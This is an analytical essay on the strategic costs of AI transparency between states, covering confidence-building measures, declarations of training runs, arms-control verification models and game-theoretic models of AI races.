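# The strategic costs of AI transparency: revealed capabilities, espionage and deception between states

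## What do states reveal when they open their AI development to others?

Transparency between states means that one government tells or shows another something about its strategic technology that it could have kept secret. In artificial intelligence this might be a count of computer chips, the result of a safety test, a report of an accident or a tour of a data centre. Governments usually do this to reassure a rival that would otherwise have to guess what they are building, and might guess wrong in ways that endanger both sides. But the rival can also use the same facts for other purposes, such as working out how far behind it is or how to catch up.

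### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure (CBM). States use CBMs, which are usually voluntary, to exchange information or limit their behaviour in order to reduce mistrust and accidental conflict. The term entered diplomacy during the Cold War, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It followed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and allow observers.

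The case for using confidence-building measures (CBMs) in AI is largely that they could help states avoid misjudging their rivals. Leaders judge a rival by what it can do and what it intends. Analysts can count tanks, but *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that as military strength moves into software, leaders may find it harder to tell who is stronger, which could lead to more miscalculation. CNAS also allows that AI might instead improve intelligence collection so much that military power becomes easier to see.

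In 2023 the AI company OpenAI and a security lab at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop to work out what CBMs for AI might look like. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of that workshop, list these:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards, in which a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and how it did in tests
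- watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-made content
- joint red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and tabletop exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

The ways states can open their AI development to others differ greatly in how much they reveal. A hotline reveals almost nothing about anyone's models, while a shared evaluation may reveal quite a lot. But even a hotline works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who thought that the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage.

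Washington and Beijing have since taken some steps towards such measures. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued beforehand for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. By November Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. So far the two sides have mostly promised to talk, and to do so early when something goes wrong, which is a much smaller step than telling a rival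 what one is building.

### From chips to deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers build these models in stages, and a government could disclose some facts about each stage fairly comfortably but would guard others.

**Chips and data centres.** AI development depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government could therefore publish a national chip count and a list of major sites without revealing much, since buildings of that size are hard to hide anyway. It would be more reluctant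 to reveal how the chips are connected or what they are currently used for, and even more reluctant to open military sites. Barnett expects that some states will keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them.

**Data.** Developers then collect the text, computer code, images and, increasingly, material written by other AI models that the model will learn from. A developer can disclose the broad categories and rough quantity, but the exact mixture and the rules for removing bad material are trade secrets. If the model is for military use, the data may also be classified, because radar recordings, for example, can reveal information about the radar itself.

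At the start of a training run, a model is a huge set of more or less random numbers. The chips run a piece of data through it, compare its prediction with the right answer, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the next prediction is a little better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. A government could declare the run's start date, length and total compute, but it would want to protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models.

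These secrets are hard to guard because they are often short enough for an engineer to remember and take away without copying a file. They are also valuable. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that very wide range, a year of better methods is equivalent to tripling the number of chips.

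A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and whoever copies them has the model. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. A government could safely disclose that a model exists, and perhaps its size, but it has no good reason to hand over the weights as reassurance unless the developer has already published them.

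Before release, developers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Shoker and colleagues distinguish between the two: knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a safety mitigation. Companies can disclose the two separately, so they often share research on safeguards while withholding research on performance. Readers of a system card learn roughly what the model can do, but they don't get access to the model or the research details they would need to rebuild it. The sensitive part is the raw test material behind the card, including the prompts that got past the safeguards.

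Outsiders also have trouble reproducing the results in system cards, because the cards often describe the base model, before the developer has added its safeguards, while outsiders can usually use only the finished version. This matters in dealings between states because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their base models can do.

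**Deployment.** Finally, the developer puts the model into products, and armed forces put it into their own systems. One kind of disclosure at this stage is the incident report. Participants in the 2023 workshop did not settle what should count as an incident or how to ensure that reports are accurate, but they distinguished large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign, from the discovery that a model has a new and dangerous ability. A government that reports such a discovery also reveals what its models can now do.

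The other concerns military uses. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Stating this principle reveals little about either side's secrets. But to show that a particular command system keeps a human in charge, a military would have to explain how the system works, and probably when it fails.

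### Who holds the secrets, and who reads the disclosure

Governments hold little of this information themselves, because private companies develop most of the leading models. A government that promises to declare training runs must first obtain the details from these companies, by law or by agreement, and the companies worry about their competitors at least as much as about foreign powers. Where domestic law requires companies to publish information, foreign governments can read it too.

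Companies can also act before governments do. Puscas notes that states in talks on outer space spent so long balancing transparency against national security that the process stalled, and that commercial operators, who had investments to protect, meanwhile began to define best practices.

A public disclosure reaches partner governments and rival intelligence services as well as the public. When a company publishes a system card for its customers, foreign analysts can also read it. A confidential note between governments reaches fewer readers, unless someone leaks or steals it.

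Intelligence analysts will usually read a declaration alongside the results of unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival without its help, through satellites, intercepts, spies and open sources. A figure that looks harmless on its own may therefore fill a gap in what they know.

### A promise to declare training runs

Suppose two rival states, A and B, promise to tell each other about every training run above a set amount of compute, say 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each declaration gives the site, the start and end dates, and the total compute. Barnett discusses a much stricter arrangement, in which states prohibit runs above a threshold.

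If state A's satellites detect a large new data centre in state B, and B has not promised to declare its training runs, A's analysts cannot tell whether the centre is training a powerful new model or answering customers' questions. A cautious government will plan for the more worrying possibility. If B declares its runs, and A has reason to believe the declarations, A can stop preparing for projects that do not exist.

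But A learns more than B has written down. The total compute of a run is, roughly:

*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × length of the run in seconds*

Suppose B declares a run of 10^26 operations that lasted 29 days, but does not mention chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and B's engineers get 40 per cent of that in practice, B must have used about 100,000 chips. A's analysts will not know the exact percentage, but if they can place it between 30 and 50 per cent, they can still estimate that B used between about 80,000 and 133,000 chips, which is good enough for most intelligence purposes.

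That estimate may alarm the rival. If A believed that B could gather only 20,000 chips, an honest declaration of a higher number may lead A to speed up its own development. CNAS describes how states that fear others will deploy military AI first may cut short their own testing and field systems that are not ready.

The declaration might also **help A catch up**. Suppose B also releases the model, and A finds that it matches A's best system, which took three times as much compute to train. A's researchers now know that a more efficient method exists and roughly how much compute it saves. They still have to find the method, because the compute figure doesn't show how the model was trained, but they know the search is worthwhile.

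A also needs verification, which means checking whether B's declarations are true and its promises kept. Unilateral monitoring can do only part of this, since satellites can find a building and perhaps estimate its power supply, but they cannot see what the chips inside are computing. For that, A needs cooperative monitoring, which is watching a rival with its consent, through inspectors, sensors, data or overflights. B may reasonably fear that this will admit spies. An inspector sent to confirm the length of a training run will also see the cooling system and network cabling, and meet the staff. A monitoring device attached to the chips could give A access to B's network if A has tampered with it. A wants to see enough to be sure, while B wants to show as little as possible, a conflict often called the transparency–security trade-off.

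If B keeps the inspectors out, A risks **being lied to**. B could leave a training run off the list or carry it out at a military site. It could split the work between several smaller clusters, a technique called distributed training, hoping that A never notices how much computing power it used in total. B might even declare a run that never happened, to look stronger than it is.

A would also struggle to tell from the outside whether a false declaration was a lie or a mistake. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states submit yearly forms about their laboratories and research. Puscas found that some states make mistakes in these forms because they lack time or their agencies coordinate poorly, while others may report no major changes even as their biotechnology industries advance rapidly.

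B could also keep its promise without A learning what it has built. Suppose a model with a worrying level of ability takes 10^26 operations to train this year. If methods improve at the slow end of the range that Barnett cites, B can train an equally capable model next year with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and at the fast end with about 1.7 × 10^24. Both figures are below the threshold, so B has nothing to declare, and A will be wrong if it takes that silence to mean that B has built no such model.

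## Why does checking a rival's compliance tend to expose its secrets?

A government that has promised not to build a weapon can usually prove it kept its word by letting its rival inspect its sites. But an inspector who can see that the weapon is absent can also see what is there instead. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when a deal would save both sides money.

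Coe and Vaynman think the more familiar explanation, that states fear secret cheating, must be incomplete, because a state that wants to be believed can always allow more inspection. They built a mathematical model to work out why states so often refuse.

### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. The two are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, over many rounds. Each round goes like this:

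1. A either offers B a peaceful settlement or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
2. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. This costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Everyone learns of a success at once, since B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.
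4. If the investment fails, A may still find out that B tried. If B is closed, A has only its own satellites, intercepts and spies, and detects the attempt with probability *τc*. If B is open, the probability is *τo*, which is higher.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. A may put up with this, or it may respond with arms or war. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms in return. A deal without inspections can work only if:

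*δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

Here *δ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes the next round count for less than this one. *S* is the surplus, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and also the most that A can offer B as a reward. *G* is B's gain from arming, which is what B would get once armed minus what it would get after A caught and punished it.

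The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeded or because it failed and A noticed. Rearranging gives the lowest detection chance that will deter B:

*τ ≥ [(δλG − k) ÷ δS − λ] ÷ (1 − λ)*

A deal requires a minimum chance of detection. In an invented example, the discount factor is 0.9, arming has a 0.2 chance of success, the arming cost is 0.05, the surplus is 1 and the gain from arming is 4. B's temptation to cheat is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.67, and its expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72*τ*, where *τ* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. The two are equal when *τ* is about 0.68, so A needs at least a 68 per cent chance of detection. If A's satellites and spies already provide 70 per cent, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.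 If they provide only 40 per cent, B has to allow more scrutiny.

The floor rises with the gain from arming. If the gain is 2 instead of 4, the floor drops to 0.18, and if the gain is 5, it rises to 0.93. One secret bomb matters much more when nobody is supposed to have any, which is why, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

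There is also a ceiling, because openness changes how A would do in a conflict. Monitors who have walked around B's bases know better where to strike, and if they learn enough, A will prefer attacking or out-arming B to keeping the deal. B, for its part, can always shut the monitors out and arm openly. Leaving aside the discounting between rounds, an open deal holds only if:

*what A could get by turning on an open B + what B could get by closing and arming ≤ everything the two could share in peace*

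Only the first term grows as B opens up, so there is some level of openness beyond which the deal breaks down. Suppose that in the invented example this ceiling is a detection chance of 0.80. Any arrangement that gives A between 0.68 and 0.80 will then satisfy both sides. But if the ceiling is 0.55, the least that would reassure A is more than B can safely allow, and there is no deal, although both would have been better off with one. (The example keeps the surplus and the gain fixed as B opens up. In the full model, what A learns can also change how it would punish B, which shifts the floor.)

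Coe and Vaynman also show that if A learned nothing of military use from monitoring, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal. The obstacle is therefore that A cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

Both states in the model know all these quantities, but real governments have to guess them. A monitor that underestimates its rival's fear of exposure may take a refusal as proof of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq before the 2003 war.

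### What else is in the building?

How much B gives away depends partly on what other secrets it keeps near the thing A wants to check. Coe and Vaynman call these co-located secrets. They compare two possible bans, one on making the material for nuclear bombs and one on turning that material into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Weapons work is quick and small enough that a state could do it at any of its military bases and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. A monitor would have to visit many bases, where it could see other military secrets.

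Inspection also exposes more in a closed state than in an open one. Inspectors may discover the state of the economy, the extent of corruption, or discontent among officers if the government controls the press and the army runs the factories, but they will learn relatively little that isn't already public if the press is free and civilian firms own the sites. The superpowers disagreed about inspection along roughly these lines. Allan Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published in 1985, describes how Washington regarded promises without controls as empty, while Moscow regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage.

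### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

After the First World War the great powers discussed limits on their navies, armies and air forces, but agreed only on the navies. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspections, and the British Admiralty considered inspecting the number of ships and the size of their guns "clearly unnecessary". A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress.

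Air and land forces were much harder to watch from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision worked. But Germany had lost a war and could not refuse. When France asked for inspections as part of a general arms agreement, Britain would not accept them.

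Britain feared that inspections would reveal its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried about how France would react. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and inspectors might have shown the French that the guarantee was worthless. The United States had a more conventional fear, that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

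This fits the model well. States could observe warships well enough from outside to make a deal without inspections. Verifying limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspections that revealed too much.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1990. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the total size of the races, not the share of spending that the trade-off caused. The superpowers would have kept large forces under almost any treaty, and some of the talks may have failed for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. Still, the problem arose in some of the largest arms races in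 history.

### Who decides how much checking is enough?

Earlier scholars, including Krass, Nancy Gallagher and Lewis Dunn, knew that fear of spying hindered arms control, but thought domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. A treaty needs support at home, and its opponents can say that the proposed checks are too weak. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents are powerful only because the trade-off is severe. If the rival could safely accept more intrusive inspections, it would, and the opponents would have little left to object to.

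This reply is persuasive if the hawks have a fixed standard that good inspections could meet, but less so if they raise the standard whenever the other side gets close to it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, draws on Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" checking is a political judgement. Scientists can say how small an explosion their instruments will detect and how often those instruments will raise a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as they did in 1963 when the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over the yearly number of test-ban inspections.

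Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a very large hole. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on the geology, the difficulty of the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard to adopt. Krass had reached a similar view in the SIPRI study, concluding that there was no general answer to how much verification is enough and that states would have to negotiate it for each agreement.

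So the floor in the model is partly a matter of political argument, not just engineering measurement. Daley describes a harmful cycle that could develop with AI. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves the monitor less certain. Opponents of the deal in the monitoring state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis software may not help, because a monitor that can extract more evidence of cheating from the same data can probably extract more secrets too.

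### Why some technologies are easier to check

Coe and Vaynman explain when a deal is possible but say less about which technologies allow one. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology affect whether a deal is possible.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a state develops it, where and how the state deploys it, and how fast the civilian version could become a weapon. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, the monitor needs to look more closely, which in Coe and Vaynman's account raises the minimum transparency needed to check compliance.

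**Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. A widely used technology tends to be cheap and to be found in many places alongside other things, so an inspector who comes to check one use sees many others. A state will therefore accept less inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on both properties, some in more than one period, and compared the results with the history of arms control.

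| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits with few difficulties over civilian rockets | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, and relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

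They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

A technology can become harder to inspect without exposing secrets as its uses change. In the early years of spaceflight, satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, both superpowers depended on satellites for much more, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures inspections required could "create an unacceptable risk".

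Missiles, by contrast, became easier to monitor. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the success of the SALT I talks, after a similar attempt had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves had also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military and civilian rockets from the same facilities, but by the end of the decade the military ones sat in hardened silos and looked quite different. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

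### Data centres, weights and algorithms

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably lie deep in its code, and armed forces and businesses will use AI for so many things that inspecting one system could reveal others. They suggest that states might do better to agree on how they use AI than on what they may possess. They admit, however, that a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

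Their evidence does not fully support this forecast. They excluded technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI itself as an enabling technology, so the forecast applies the theory to a kind of case they did not test. It also treats AI as one thing, although the parts of an AI programme differ a good deal on both properties.

Data centres are the most promising place to check compliance without exposing secrets. The largest are easy to find but hard to classify from outside, because the same chips can do military or civilian work. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think an inspector who walked through one would learn little beyond what the inspection is meant to check, namely the layout, the equipment and how it is connected. Armed forces may still object, because a list of where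 they keep their chips would also help an attacker. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to count, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or germs.

Model weights are hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The same file could answer a customer's question or help plan a military operation, and a monitor could not tell which from its size or format. The owner also cannot hand over the file for examination without giving away the model.

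**Algorithms** are even harder to inspect without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues describe them as potentially extremely sensitive, and expect that governing them would require controls on the people who know them. An inspector checking chips might notice something else in the room, but one who reads and understands a secret training method learns the secret by doing the job, so states can safely allow almost no openness about their algorithms.

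For this reason, Harack and colleagues build most of their proposals around chips. They also object that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider tools that might let a state prove a claim about its computing without revealing the details. If such tools work, they could let states check more without exposing secrets, even when the technology being checked is widely used.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think states could agree to a narrower ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from ordinary AI work, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it.

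The first point depends on the project staying large and in one place. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms could change this. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, plan for both possibilities. The second point is weaker than it looks because, although the system may not exist yet, commercial products already rely on the chips, engineers and methods needed to build it.

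Katzke and Futerman also argue that states would accept quite a high risk of exposure, because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous. In the Coe–Vaynman model, a larger surplus from a deal does lower the floor. But if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, the gain from cheating may be larger too. Doubling both in the invented example raises the floor from 0.68 to 0.72, so the higher stakes make a deal no easier to check. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a state gains little from cheating if doing so is likely to start a war or if the state is likely to lose control of what it builds. This is a reasonable answer, but it applies only to governments that believe cheating carries those risks.

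The two works agree that states should keep AI data centres they may one day open to inspectors away from their military secrets. Katzke and Futerman would separate the clusters that train the most advanced models from the computers that run AI for the armed forces. Harack and colleagues want governments to adopt the rule now, because moving equipment out of a shared site later could be expensive. The rule will be hardest to apply where, as Daley warns, a single cluster serves researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once.

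## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race more dangerous?

A disclosure can do harm even if it reveals nothing that would help a rival attack. A government that learns its rival is only weeks behind may skip safety tests to stay in front, while one that learns its rival is years behind can take its time. Economists and political scientists who have modeled such races disagree about whether openness helps, partly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

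### A race the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

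A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare three assumptions about what the teams know. With two teams, the safety levels are as follows (never more than 1):

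- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose *µ* ÷ (2 × enmity).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + enmity), so weak teams take the biggest risks.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead ÷ enmity, so it takes the biggest risks when the race is close.

The last rule follows from what the laggard could do. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 are 0.3 apart in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the laggard has nothing to gain by overtaking it but the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

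Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Neither capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, the danger increases as the teams know more. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When *µ* is large, a race between two weak teams is much less common than a close race between two teams of any strength.

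The third row is an exception to the curse. When enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more relative to skill, teams that know each other's strength are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team with a comfortable lead knows that it has one.

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but governments can hardly choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A state whose companies train frontier models now knows much more about its own position, so the practical question is whether it should also know its rival's.

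### When the leader might lose

Research involves luck, so the stronger competitor doesn't always get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to the model and apply it to two states. Performance is still capability minus safety, but it now affects only the odds:

*chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in performance))*

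Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Against an equal rival, A could gain a lead of 0.2 by lowering its safety level by 0.2. With that lead, its chance of winning is 55 per cent if *m* is 1 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

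In the model, states that learn about a rival's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's equations, for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
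| 0.2 | 4% | 58% | 83% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 14% |

Learning that the gap is 1 rather than 0 makes an enormous difference in a very decisive race. When the race is indecisive, even equal rivals take every precaution, because rushing would hardly improve their odds of winning. The small risk that remains at *m* = 2 comes mainly from the trailing rival trying to catch up.

A government deciding whether to support openness doesn't know which capability gap it will reveal, so Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible gaps. They prove that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability. Whether also knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer depends on decisiveness, *m*. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

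This is because closely matched states respond most strongly to changes in decisiveness. When *m* falls, each gains much less by cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. A weak state that cannot see its rival's progress also becomes more careful, but more slowly.

The harm from openness can also be modest. With the same enmity and maximum capability, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. So in this example the added risk from openness disappears again when the race becomes extremely decisive, although it would persist if capabilities varied more widely.

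Greater enmity leads to less safety in all three information conditions. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "enmity" to mean both old hostility and how much a state would lose if its rival got the technology first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Risk also rises when the losing state's tests could cause a disaster, because each state then bears only part of the consequences of its choices.

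Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that it had underestimated a close rival. The United States sped up its own satellite programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. In the missile race, the United States could not check Soviet boasts and built far more missiles than it needed to keep up. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it. In the space race, the United States hurried but did not risk a disaster on the scale the model assumes.

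### Fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. The United States did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this partly explains why it put development ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

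Good information about Germany might therefore have made the project slower and more careful, or even prevented it. In the model's terms, the Americans were well ahead but feared that the race was close or that they were behind. But Germany probably could not have reassured them. A German statement that no bomb was coming would have been worthless in wartime, and no German government would have let in American inspectors.

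Ignorance of a rival's progress doesn't explain all the risks taken in a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after the German surrender. By then the project had its own momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Information that could have prevented a race at the start may not be enough to stop it later.

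The project also became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 American scientists could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Spending rose steeply, to 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944. If AI follows the same path, a disclosure that is harmless early in a race could become dangerous near the end.

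### Does good security make rivals more afraid?

Protecting AI secrets can have the same effect as German secrecy, although states usually treat it as purely beneficial. If state B protects its laboratories so well that state A's spies learn nothing, A can't steal B's model. But A also can't rule out that B is about to build something decisive, and may speed up its own work in response. On this view, some leakage is stabilising, just as it helps nuclear powers to know roughly how many warheads the other side has.

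Relying on theft for reassurance is risky because the thief gains capability as well as information. Unlike counting a rival's warheads, copying a rival's weights gives a state the model itself, and perhaps help with building the next one. In the table above, suppose B leads by 1 in a race with a decisiveness of 20. If both sides know this, the chance of disaster is 14 per cent. If A then steals enough to close the gap to 0.2, and both sides know that too, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

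Good security might also preserve B's lead, giving it time for safety tests or negotiations. But B might just as easily use that time to extend its lead, particularly if it worries that A will catch up by other means.

B could try to reassure A while keeping the weights safe, for instance by letting A's experts query the model remotely to learn roughly how capable it is. But the experts would have to trust that this was B's best model and that B had not made it perform worse on purpose. The case against extreme secrecy is strongest where A can get reliable information without access to the weights, and much weaker where A can learn about B's progress only through theft.

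### Watching a rival over time

In both models so far, each competitor chooses its safety level once. Real governments can watch a rival and respond. Openness may therefore make a state more willing to slow down, because it can expect to notice quickly if the other side speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can "pace" by advancing no faster than safety research, or they can race.

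In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Pacing can last only if the danger outweighs what a firm would gain by racing ahead. If it does, a firm that slows down can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms keep new models internal for a fixed period before deploying them, and that rivals see only the deployed ones. If this lag is six months and safety research advances at half a firm's top speed, a firm that abandons pacing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the danger is low, firms won't pace however short the lag is. When it is intermediate, they will pace only if the lag is short enough, and when it is high, they will pace however long the lag is.

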